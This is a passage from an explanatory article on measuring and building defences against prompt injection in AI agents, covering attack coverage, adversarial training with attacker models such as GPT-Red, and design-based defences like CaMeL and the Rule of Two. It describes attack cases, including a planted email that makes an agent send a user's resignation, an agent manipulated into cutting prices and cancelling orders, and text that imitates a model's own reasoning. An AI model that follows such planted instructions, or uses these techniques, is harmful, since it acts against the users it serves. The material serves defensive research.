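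The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Testing Opus only with those attacks would have given it a perfect score, even though contestants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

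A few people made a large difference to the contest's results. The organisers identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of the groups, a single person contributed every attack. One of those groups worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person hadn't entered, the models might have looked noticeably safer.

A single round of testing soon goes out of date because attacks and models keep changing. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models.

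### Coverage and the weakest technique

Even an adaptive test can miss a whole kind of attack. Coverage, the share of distinct attack techniques that a test includes, matters because an attacker can choose whichever technique works best. A product is therefore only as robust as its resistance to the technique it handles worst.

Suppose T is the set of all techniques, and R_t is the share of scenarios in which the product survives a determined attacker who uses only technique t. The product's worst-case survival is then the minimum of R_t over every technique in T. If a test includes only some of the techniques, a smaller set S, then

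min over S of R_t ≥ min over T of R_t

because leaving techniques out can never lower the minimum. The test overstates the product's robustness unless S includes the weakest technique (or one equally weak).

For example, a product might resist each of nine attack techniques in 98 percent of scenarios, and a tenth in only 30 percent. The average is (9 × 98 + 30) / 10, or 91.2 percent, but an attacker who knows the tenth technique will succeed 70 percent of the time. Testers who didn't think of that technique will report 98 percent for both the average and the worst case. Even 30 percent may be too optimistic, since an attacker can try a second technique in the scenarios where the first one fails.

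Gaps like this occur in real products. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique that involves faking the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36 percent. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently didn't use it to full effect.

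A high success rate doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Damianakis and Psounis measured coverage with a list of 34 techniques, and counted a technique only if it produced at least one successful attack. Against one open model, an attacker called Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the version of their own attacker designed for coverage. But more than 99 percent of its successful attacks involved a claim of authority, and they included only 21 of the techniques, compared with 31 for the other attacker. A team that defended only against claims of authority might see Climbing the Hill's success rate fall sharply and wrongly conclude that the product was safe.

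Jain and colleagues saw something similar when they tested a defensive paragraph telling the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, they fell to zero. In a scenario where the attacker tries to extract a password, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both before and after the change. Despite the overall improvement, the defence would be of little use to a company that mainly needs to protect passwords.

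Any measure of coverage depends on someone's list of techniques, and nobody has a complete one. Damianakis and Psounis drew up the list they used, which gave their attacker some advantage, although the attacker also came out ahead on some measures of variety that don't use the list. They also note that the usual benchmarks for agent defences include only two to four of the list's six broad classes. A tester has to know that a class exists to notice that it is missing, so this is another way that judging a defence relies on attack knowledge.

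### Repeated tries

A 1 percent chance per attempt becomes 63 percent over 100 attempts if the attempts are independent, but real attempts usually aren't. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better than this calculation predicts, as the attacker with a memory did in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

The formula can also overestimate how often attacks succeed. In the public contest, people made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario, and 0.5 percent of them succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, about 80 percent of the scenarios would have had at least one successful attack (1 − 0.995³²⁴), but only 35 percent did. The model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, although participants could also choose which scenarios to focus on.

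Even so, testing each attack only once can seriously understate the risk, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that when the US government's AI testing institute repeated its attacks on agents, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. In the public contest, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

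### Whether these tests favour the attacker too much

All of these tests give attackers advantages that few criminals have. In the public contest, participants could read the conversation up to the point of their attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could try again after failing. The organisers describe these conditions as more permissive than the real world, and treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks.

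Results can also depend heavily on whether the defending model remembers earlier attempts. When Jain and colleagues let the model see the attacker's previous attempts, the attack success rate in three scenarios fell from 57 to 31 percent. A product that tracks suspicious behaviour might therefore do better than these benchmarks suggest, at least if the attacker can't start a new session.

A defence that fails under these conditions may still be worth having. In one challenge in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a Gemini model from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. Someone eventually got through, but a real attacker who needs nearly 30 times as many tries may give up or get caught. These figures are rough, since participants succeeded more often against some other defences than against no defence, presumably because of differences in effort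 or practice. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

These tests can still be useful without predicting how often criminals will succeed, because their purpose is to find out whether the defence works. As the filter example showed, a failed attack is much evidence of that only if the attacker was strong. If a defence survives only because the tester lacked information or gave up early, the team should know this before relying on the defence.

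The extra knowledge wasn't the main reason most of the defences failed. The contestants who broke all 40 challenges did not know which defences they faced, and the software beat MELON most of the time without any information that it was there. Criminals can also get some of the same advantages. Someone who wants to attack users of an email assistant can often open an account, practise on it for as long as they like, and then send other users only the messages that worked.

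Giving the attacker unlimited tries is harder to justify, since almost any defence will fail eventually. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attacks that would take more computing power than anyone has, as with good encryption, and attacks that would take a group of ordinary graphics processors a day. They would not call a defence secure if its only protection is that breaking it takes that day of computing. For a product that guards something of little value, though, that might be enough to deter attackers.

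A team can test a defence against both an attacker who knows the design and one who doesn't, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON, and report the number of attempts for each. The team can then compare the two results to see how much protection it would lose if the design leaked.

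## How discovered attacks are turned into more resistant models

Developers can train a model to resist the attacks that testers discover. This practice, called adversarial training, is the most direct way to turn attack knowledge into defence, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use it. Its effectiveness depends heavily on which attacks the developer collects, because a model trained to resist thousands of attacks can still fail against one of a different kind.

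### The training loop

Suppose a team wants its email assistant to stop obeying payment instructions hidden in strangers' emails. The team attacks the assistant, keeps the attacks that succeed, and retrains the model on tasks that contain them. The team then attacks the retrained model, keeps the attacks that still succeed, and trains again.

Retraining usually takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses to the attacks. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In both cases, the team has to decide what a good response is. A successful attack shows that the assistant shouldn't have added the false payment task, but the team has to specify that it should still have summarised the rest of the email.

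Ideally, the training would cover every possible attack. Let L(θ, x, a) measure how badly a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) does on task x when it faces attack a. The developer wants to find

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over a in A of L(θ, x, a) ]

where A is the set of all attacks. Nobody can search all of A, so the developer replaces it with F, the attacks found so far. The worst attack in F can be no worse than the worst in A, so the model can do perfectly in training and still have serious weaknesses. A test with poor coverage has the same limitation, but a gap in the training data affects the product itself as well as the team's opinion of it.

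Google used a loop of this kind on Gemini 2.5, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained in a blog post that May. Its researchers found that looking for weaknesses by hand was too slow, so they built software to attack Gemini continually. SecurityWeek reported that adaptive attacks had raised the success rate against the defences of the previous version, Gemini 2.0, in 16 of 24 cases. For Gemini 2.5, the software generated attacks on sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and the researchers trained the model to ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's request. Damianakis and Psounis write that the researchers used a wide variety of attacks because a model trained only on hand-written ones might not resist others. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Google said the automated attacks, "among other efforts", had significantly increased Gemini's protection, so it's unclear how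 much of the gain came from training.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the loop in a product already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacker tests each idea in a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act, and uses that record to revise the attack. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has information that theirs lack.

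OpenAI found an attack in which a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email makes the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this, prioritizing those that the current version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also include techniques it sees criminals using.

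This priority makes sense because a model has little to learn from attacks it already resists. For the same reason, the collection goes out of date as the model improves, so the developer needs an attacker that can keep finding new attacks that work.

### Training attackers and defenders together

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. The paper argues that models easily overfit to small collections of attacks, learning their particular patterns while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker and the defender at the same time.

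Each round of training pairs an ordinary task, such as reading someone's mail, with one of several defender models. The software gives the attacker, GPT-Red, a place to edit, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as leaking a password. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks then test whether the final version breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't. An invalid attack scores zero. If the attack is valid, the defender does its task with the attack in place, and the training updates both models according to their scores.

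GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack reaches its goal, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. A defender that stops work at the first suspicious email would block the attack but leave the user's task unfinished, so it can't do well just by being cautious.

The scoring rules contain a lot of defensive knowledge. People at OpenAI had to specify what the user wanted, which parts of the system an outsider could reach and what would count as harm. When GPT-Red practised jailbreaks, for instance, they rejected any attack that already contained the forbidden information and only asked the model to translate it, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

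During training, GPT-Red's success rate against a given defender rose each time it found a strategy that worked and fell as the defender learned to resist it. GPT-Red then moved on to another strategy. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, and more complex attacks emerged later.

Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether training the attacker helps. They compared three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that kept training alongside the defender. Defenders that faced the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant. This is better evidence than a comparison between successive OpenAI products, which differ in many other ways.

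Getting a variety of attacks was also difficult, because GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained against a single defender. Adding more defenders, each resistant to different things, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that had beaten one did not always work on the other eight.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent flagship models, which makes it the largest published safety training run.

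### GPT-Red as an attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from the 2025 public contest on indirect prompt injection. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers, according to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper.

The 13 percent is probably the success rate of a typical human attack, not the share of scenarios the contestants broke between them. In the original contest, people collectively broke even the most resistant model in about a third of scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates. GPT-Red may therefore be far better than a typical contestant but no better than a large crowd.

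Some of GPT-Red's advantage also came from being able to test attacks. When the ordinary GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the people. It did much better once it could try attacks on the defender and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers add that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

In another test, GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten different tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red succeeded at harder ones. GPT-Red's training evidently gave it some attacking skill that general ability didn't provide.

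GPT-Red also attacked a real agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

Through trial and error, an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own earlier thoughts. Ye and colleagues independently found the same class through their research on role confusion.

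### What GPT-5.6 learned

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way for several previous models. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's announcement.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Percentage resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 99.95 |
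| Imitations of the model's own reasoning | 95.9 |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest scenarios | Over 96 |
| Contestants' original attacks, replayed | 100 |
| Attacks, datasets and domains left out of training | Over 50, up to 89 |

Some of these improvements are large. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports a rate below 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it tested. That version failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also reports that the model's normal capabilities didn't suffer.

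The perfect score against the contestants is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI only replayed attacks that people had written for other models.

The bottom row gives the best evidence of how much attack knowledge carries over into defence. OpenAI measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on datasets it had left out of the training, and on coding agents, a whole domain it had left out. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89 percent in the best case. Its resistance clearly extended beyond the individual attacks it was trained on, but many of the held-out attacks still worked.

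These scores probably make GPT-5.6 look somewhat weaker than it is. The researchers chose the strongest attacks for one of the tests, and they say ambiguous scenarios and grading errors can prevent any model from reaching 100 percent.

However, GPT-Red wrote most of the attacks in the table, and a test that relies on GPT-Red can't reveal techniques that GPT-Red never tries. It has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or unfold over several turns of conversation. A new test by skilled people, or by an attacker with a different training history, would be more informative than another round with GPT-Red.

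### Two skills in two models

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to write attacks and GPT-5.6 to continue its task when it encounters them. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, so customers get GPT-5.6's resistance without GPT-Red's malicious skills.

This shows that a model can become more resistant by training on another model's attacks, without itself being rewarded for attacking. The arrangement resembles a company where specialist attackers report their findings to the product's owners. GPT-Red only supplied the attacks, while OpenAI's researchers designed the tasks, scoring and training that turned them into resistance.

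The case is weaker evidence on whether the two skills go together in people. Someone who studies thousands of attacks to recognise them may also learn to write them. The same could be true of GPT-5.6, but the results in the table measure only its resistance.

### More attacks and a weaker model

A tool that is better at attacking may still produce worse training data. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. The study compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two tools that train one language model to attack another. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) introduced RL-Hammer as a simple way to train a strong attacker.

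PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith seemed much more effective. It succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. At its worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obeyed the attacker in 47.5 percent of tasks. The other copy's worst rate was 27.5 percent.

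The test had only 40 tasks, so those percentages represent 19 tasks and 11. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so the two collections may have been equally good. The researchers also chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The results therefore describe known weak spots, not how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

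The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four setups the researchers tried. This adds a little support, but if each setup were equally likely to go either way, at least three would favor the smaller collection 31 percent of the time.

It's far from certain that PISmith's larger collection of attacks did any harm, but there is no sign that it made the model safer, even though PISmith had found two-thirds more attacks and broken twice as many tasks. Customers therefore learn very little when a company advertises how many successful attacks it has trained on.

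### Techniques and wordings

The researchers think the result is at least partly due to the attack tools repeating themselves. After succeeding once with a trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, a tool often reuses it in many other tasks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording. Wen and colleagues reported that RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

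Training on such a collection exposes a model to a few techniques thousands of times in slightly different words. The model can score well by learning to recognise those techniques, but it may learn little about who is entitled to give it instructions.

If the researchers are right, the harmful repetition comes from the same techniques recurring across many tasks. The number of attacks per task doesn't measure that. PISmith's collection averages about 19 attacks for each practice task that it broke, and RL-Hammer's averages about 23.

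Their account explains why thousands of extra attacks might not help, but it is less clear why they would make a model worse, especially since both collections soon stopped adding much that was new, by the researchers' own measure. Perhaps the extra repetition taught the model to rely more on a few familiar signs of an attack. The difference could also be due to chance, or to something else about the two collections.

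*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which Damianakis and Psounis cite, found that models resisted unfamiliar attacks better when a training set of the same size covered more of the skills that attackers use. Because the size was held constant, this is more direct evidence for variety than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer, although it concerns jailbreaks and not prompt injection.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) introduced a training method called RETA. In one experiment, the researchers added machine-generated attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. The increase is small, but the rate should have fallen if the number of training attacks were what mattered.

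Training on a narrow set of attacks can also make a model seem more resistant than it is. SecAlign, a defence trained on two simple types of attack, resisted stronger attacks that were not in its training. This suggested that its resistance had generalised, but Nasr and colleagues later broke its successor, Meta SecAlign.

Damianakis and Psounis report from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to attacks that have already worked. Google therefore now rewards its attacking system for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, and gives no credit for new wordings. Google hasn't published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't compare its results with anyone else's.

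PIPETTE, a similar system built by the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a new technique. OpenAI encourages variety less directly, by making GPT-Red face many different defenders. Sorting attacks by technique requires some idea of how each one works, because two attacks can use the same technique with completely different wording. So even a team that repairs its model entirely by retraining benefits from someone who can explain the attacks.

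Standard injection attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time, on average, against the two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. The models' resistance can't be attributed to attack variety alone, because PIPETTE also trains the model to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request.

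RETA measures what a check of this kind adds. It starts with a model that has had ordinary supervised fine-tuning on attacks, then trains it to reason about the user's task. The added training cut the success rate of fixed attacks that were not in the training data from 19.6 to 4.19 percent. Against an adaptive attacker, the rate fell from 40 to 27.5 percent, a smaller proportional improvement. Part of PIPETTE's success therefore probably comes from teaching the model to keep track of its task, which doesn't require knowing how any particular attack works.

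### The pasted-text problem

Training data can also include attacks in too few places. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, the material an agent gets back when it searches the web or opens an email. Damianakis and Psounis report a side effect of this training, citing the model's system card, a document about its capabilities and safety. Early snapshots of the model, saved partway through training, became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

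The text of an invoice email arrives as a tool result if the assistant opens the email itself, but as part of the user's message if the user pastes it into the chat and asks for a summary. A model that sees attacks only in tool results during training might learn to distrust tool results, rather than the broader lesson of distrusting any instructions the user didn't write. It might even learn to treat instructions in the user's message as safe. That would explain Anthropic's finding, though it is only a guess about what happened inside the model.

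Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the finished model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. It also warns that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, mentions the pasted-text problem among the behaviours developers may see and advises them to mark pasted text in users' messages.

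A team that tested only tool results would have seen the model improve and had no reason to look for a new weakness. To find it, someone had to think of the different ways a stranger's words can reach the model. That requires knowing how people use the product at least as much as skill at writing attacks.

### Repairs outside the model

Marking pasted text is a change to the software around the model, and attacks often show where such changes would help. OpenAI says many of the attacks on Atlas revealed possible improvements to its monitoring, the safety instructions given to the model and other safeguards in the system. Retraining the model on those attacks would not, by itself, have produced these improvements.

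In the resignation letter example, retraining makes the agent less likely to obey the planted email. Someone who studies the attack can also ask whether an agent should be able to send such a letter without the user's approval. OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and thinks it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Further rounds of training can make successful attacks rarer, but the developer can't know which techniques are missing from its collection of known attacks. A confirmation step gives the user a chance to stop a harmful action even if the attack used one of those missing techniques.

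## Defences that do not depend on knowing the attack

Engineers can go beyond confirmation steps and design the whole product to limit what outside text can cause, whatever it contains. This is the strongest argument that attack knowledge and defensive knowledge are separate skills. If no email can make the assistant send money, the team doesn't need to know the thousands of ways an attacker might try to trick it by email. The team needs to understand access control (who may do what), information flow (where data comes from and where it may go) and software architecture, all of which engineers can learn without ever attacking a language model.

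### Assuming that attackers can fool the model

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix like the one for SQL injection, and argues that designers should assume an attacker can take over the model. They should ask what the worst outcome would be if that attacker had direct access to all of the model's tools, then limit the damage with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code whose rules no prompt can override. If the remaining risk is too high, he writes, the product may not be a good use for a language model.

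He recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to send any while it is reading a stranger's email.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the ideas behind such rules to security research from the 1970s, decades before anyone knew about prompt injection. Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs. A reference monitor is a checkpoint that every action has to pass through, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to verify. Information-flow control means labelling data by its source and by who may see it, keeping the labels attached as a program processes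 the data, and checking them before the data reaches anything sensitive.

The advantage over adversarial training is easy to state. Let u be the user's request and d the outside data. Suppose the agent makes its plan from u alone, and the plan allows a set of actions P(u), such as "search mail" and "send mail". If T(u, d) is the set of actions the agent actually takes, the design guarantees that

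T(u, d) ⊆ P(u) for every d

This guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of, because P(u) does not depend on d. But the actions in P(u) may still be harmful, and their details, such as the text of a message, can depend on d.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning) is probably the best-known design of this kind. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between a privileged model, which can use tools, and a quarantined model, which can't. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

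Suppose the user tells the email assistant, "Find the latest invoice from our printing company and send the amount due to Priya in accounts." The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that searches the mailbox for the invoice, extracts the amount and sends it to Priya. The model writes the program without seeing the contents of any email, so no email can add a step.

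An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When it finds the invoice, it passes the email to the quarantined model to extract the amount. Hidden instructions in the email may well corrupt that model's output, but the model has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores this value in a variable. The privileged model's program can refer to the variable by name, but the privileged model never receives the value.

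The interpreter also attaches tags, known as capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from the value inherits its tags, so the tags on the message to Priya show that part of it came from the printing company's email.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For example, a policy might let the assistant send an email only if the addresses came from the user and the recipients are allowed to read everything in the message.

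If the invoice contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, they will fail because the program has no step that forwards the mailbox. The tags and policies are for harder cases, such as when the user asks the assistant to send a query to "the address on the invoice". The program then contains a legitimate sending step, but the attacker could choose the recipient. The policy can block that call because the tag shows that the address came from the invoice.

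*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimated how much of this protection comes from planning in advance. It paired 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo with nine attacks each, for 144 combinations. In 97, the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, the plan could include everything the attacker needed, so planning ahead wouldn't be enough.

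They also ran CaMeL on these tasks with its policies on and off, using two models. All 588 attacks in the completed runs failed with the policies on, and 5 of 622 succeeded with them off. The policies made little difference here, but AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew which steps the plan was likely to contain could target the 47 combinations where the policies matter most.

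### What CaMeL costs the user

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers found that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, so it costs more to run.

Other researchers have found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In the banking tests, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on each model with policies, compared with 32 on one model and 34 on the other without them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, on the whole of AgentDojo, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, completed 59 and let 24 attacks through.

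The models and set-ups varied, so these results don't contradict the designers' 77 percent. Both teams were also comparing CaMeL with a system of their own and had little reason to make it perform as well as it could. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and found the same pattern. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most.

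CaMeL does worst when the right next step depends on what the agent finds along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks of this sort. For example, a checkout page might include an instruction to log in first, and an agent that ignores all outside instructions will get stuck there. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of the tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53 percent of the tasks, and 38 percent of the attacks succeeded.

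Li and colleagues designed every task to require replanning, compared with only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so they couldn't get help with an unexpected step. An assistant that mostly finds and forwards information would lose much less usefulness than these results suggest, while one that runs errands across the web might be useless.

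### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all based on the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

- Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
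- Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers.
- Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text.
- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program that calls tools and other models, as in CaMeL.
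- Context minimisation: the system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, so that instructions in the prompt can't affect the answer.

Each pattern gives up some generality. In the map-reduce pattern, an assistant looking for this month's invoices gives each file to a fresh copy of the model and asks whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the assistant treats any other file. This works well for sorting files but can't answer a question that requires comparing them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with current language models, so they ask which narrower agents can be both useful and safe.

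Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

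The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because Meta's last property includes any change the agent makes as well as sending information out. An agent that deletes an important email would break the rule even if no data left the company.

A team can apply the rule without knowing any attacks. It only has to list what the agent reads, what it can access and what it can do.

### Two designs for the email assistant

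If the team rebuilds its email assistant on the code-then-execute pattern, the assistant can then take only the actions in the program it wrote from the user's request. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program only reads and summarises it, so no email can make the assistant add a payment task or send a message.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the user can still ask for most of what they want, because the choice and order of an email assistant's actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. That seems right for requests like "tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week". But the user can no longer say "deal with whatever came in this morning", because the assistant can't plan the steps without reading the mail.

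A request to "reply with the information the sender is asking for" falls in between. The assistant can plan to read the email, search for the information and send a reply, but the sender influences what it searches for and what it writes back. If a policy forbids sending private information to outsiders, many honest customers won't get their answers unless the user approves each reply.

Under the Rule of Two, the team instead chooses which of the three properties to restrict. Meta works through this choice for a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, and the table applies it to our assistant.

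| Restriction | What the assistant can't do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read mail from anyone outside a trusted list | Summaries of mail from new customers and other strangers |
| Private data | Open the real mailbox or other sensitive systems | Almost everything, since this suits only a test environment |
| Changes and outside communication | Write to anyone outside a trusted list without approval | Automatic replies to new contacts |

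Most teams would probably choose the last row, because people need to read mail from strangers more often than they need to send replies without checking them. To follow the rule fully, the team would also have to require approval for adding tasks, deleting messages and making any other change. In the invoice fraud that Barracuda described, the user would then see the false payment task before the assistant added it.

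Much of the protection then depends on the user reading what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this fairly easy in a desktop program but much harder through a voice interface. Even a careful user could miss information that an attacker has hidden in a draft. Meta also warns that users may approve actions without checking them, and accepts that the rule is a poor fit for some products, such as agents that work in the background with nobody watching.

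### Checking what the model sends out

A team can also check the model's answers. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this and several defences that act earlier in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave a chatbot a system prompt containing three invented secrets (an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code), five general instructions and a name for the bot. An automated attacker then tried to extract this text. It made ten attempts per round and used the results to improve its next attempts.

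Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. One had no defence, five had a single defence that either screened the user's input or told the model how to treat it, and one had only an output filter. The last two combined all the defences, one with the output filter and one without it. With each of the five single defences, the model leaked most or all of the protected text after 39 to 277 rounds. The two configurations with the output filter had no leaks in a reported total of 15,000 attacks, although the paper also describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

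The filter was ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text copied from the system prompt, which included the three secrets. It did not protect other private data or restrict what an agent could do. The automatic scoring also looked for exact copies, so the filter blocked almost exactly what the scoring counted as a leak. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in another form, the result would still have been zero leaks.

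The combination without the filter also did better than the headline result suggests. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.10, and each exposed secret added 0.30. So it never revealed a whole secret word for word, even though each of its defences had failed on its own. It might have failed too in a longer test, but the experiment doesn't show that only an output filter can protect secrets. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

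The filter works because the defenders know exactly which text to protect, such as the passwords in a system prompt. They couldn't list every confidential sentence in a user's mailbox. For passwords, Deep and colleagues also recommend an even better solution, which is to keep them out of the prompt and let a separate service use them on the model's behalf. A team can understand why this works without studying attacks, because the model can't reveal a password it never receives.

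### Deciding what to trust and what to forbid

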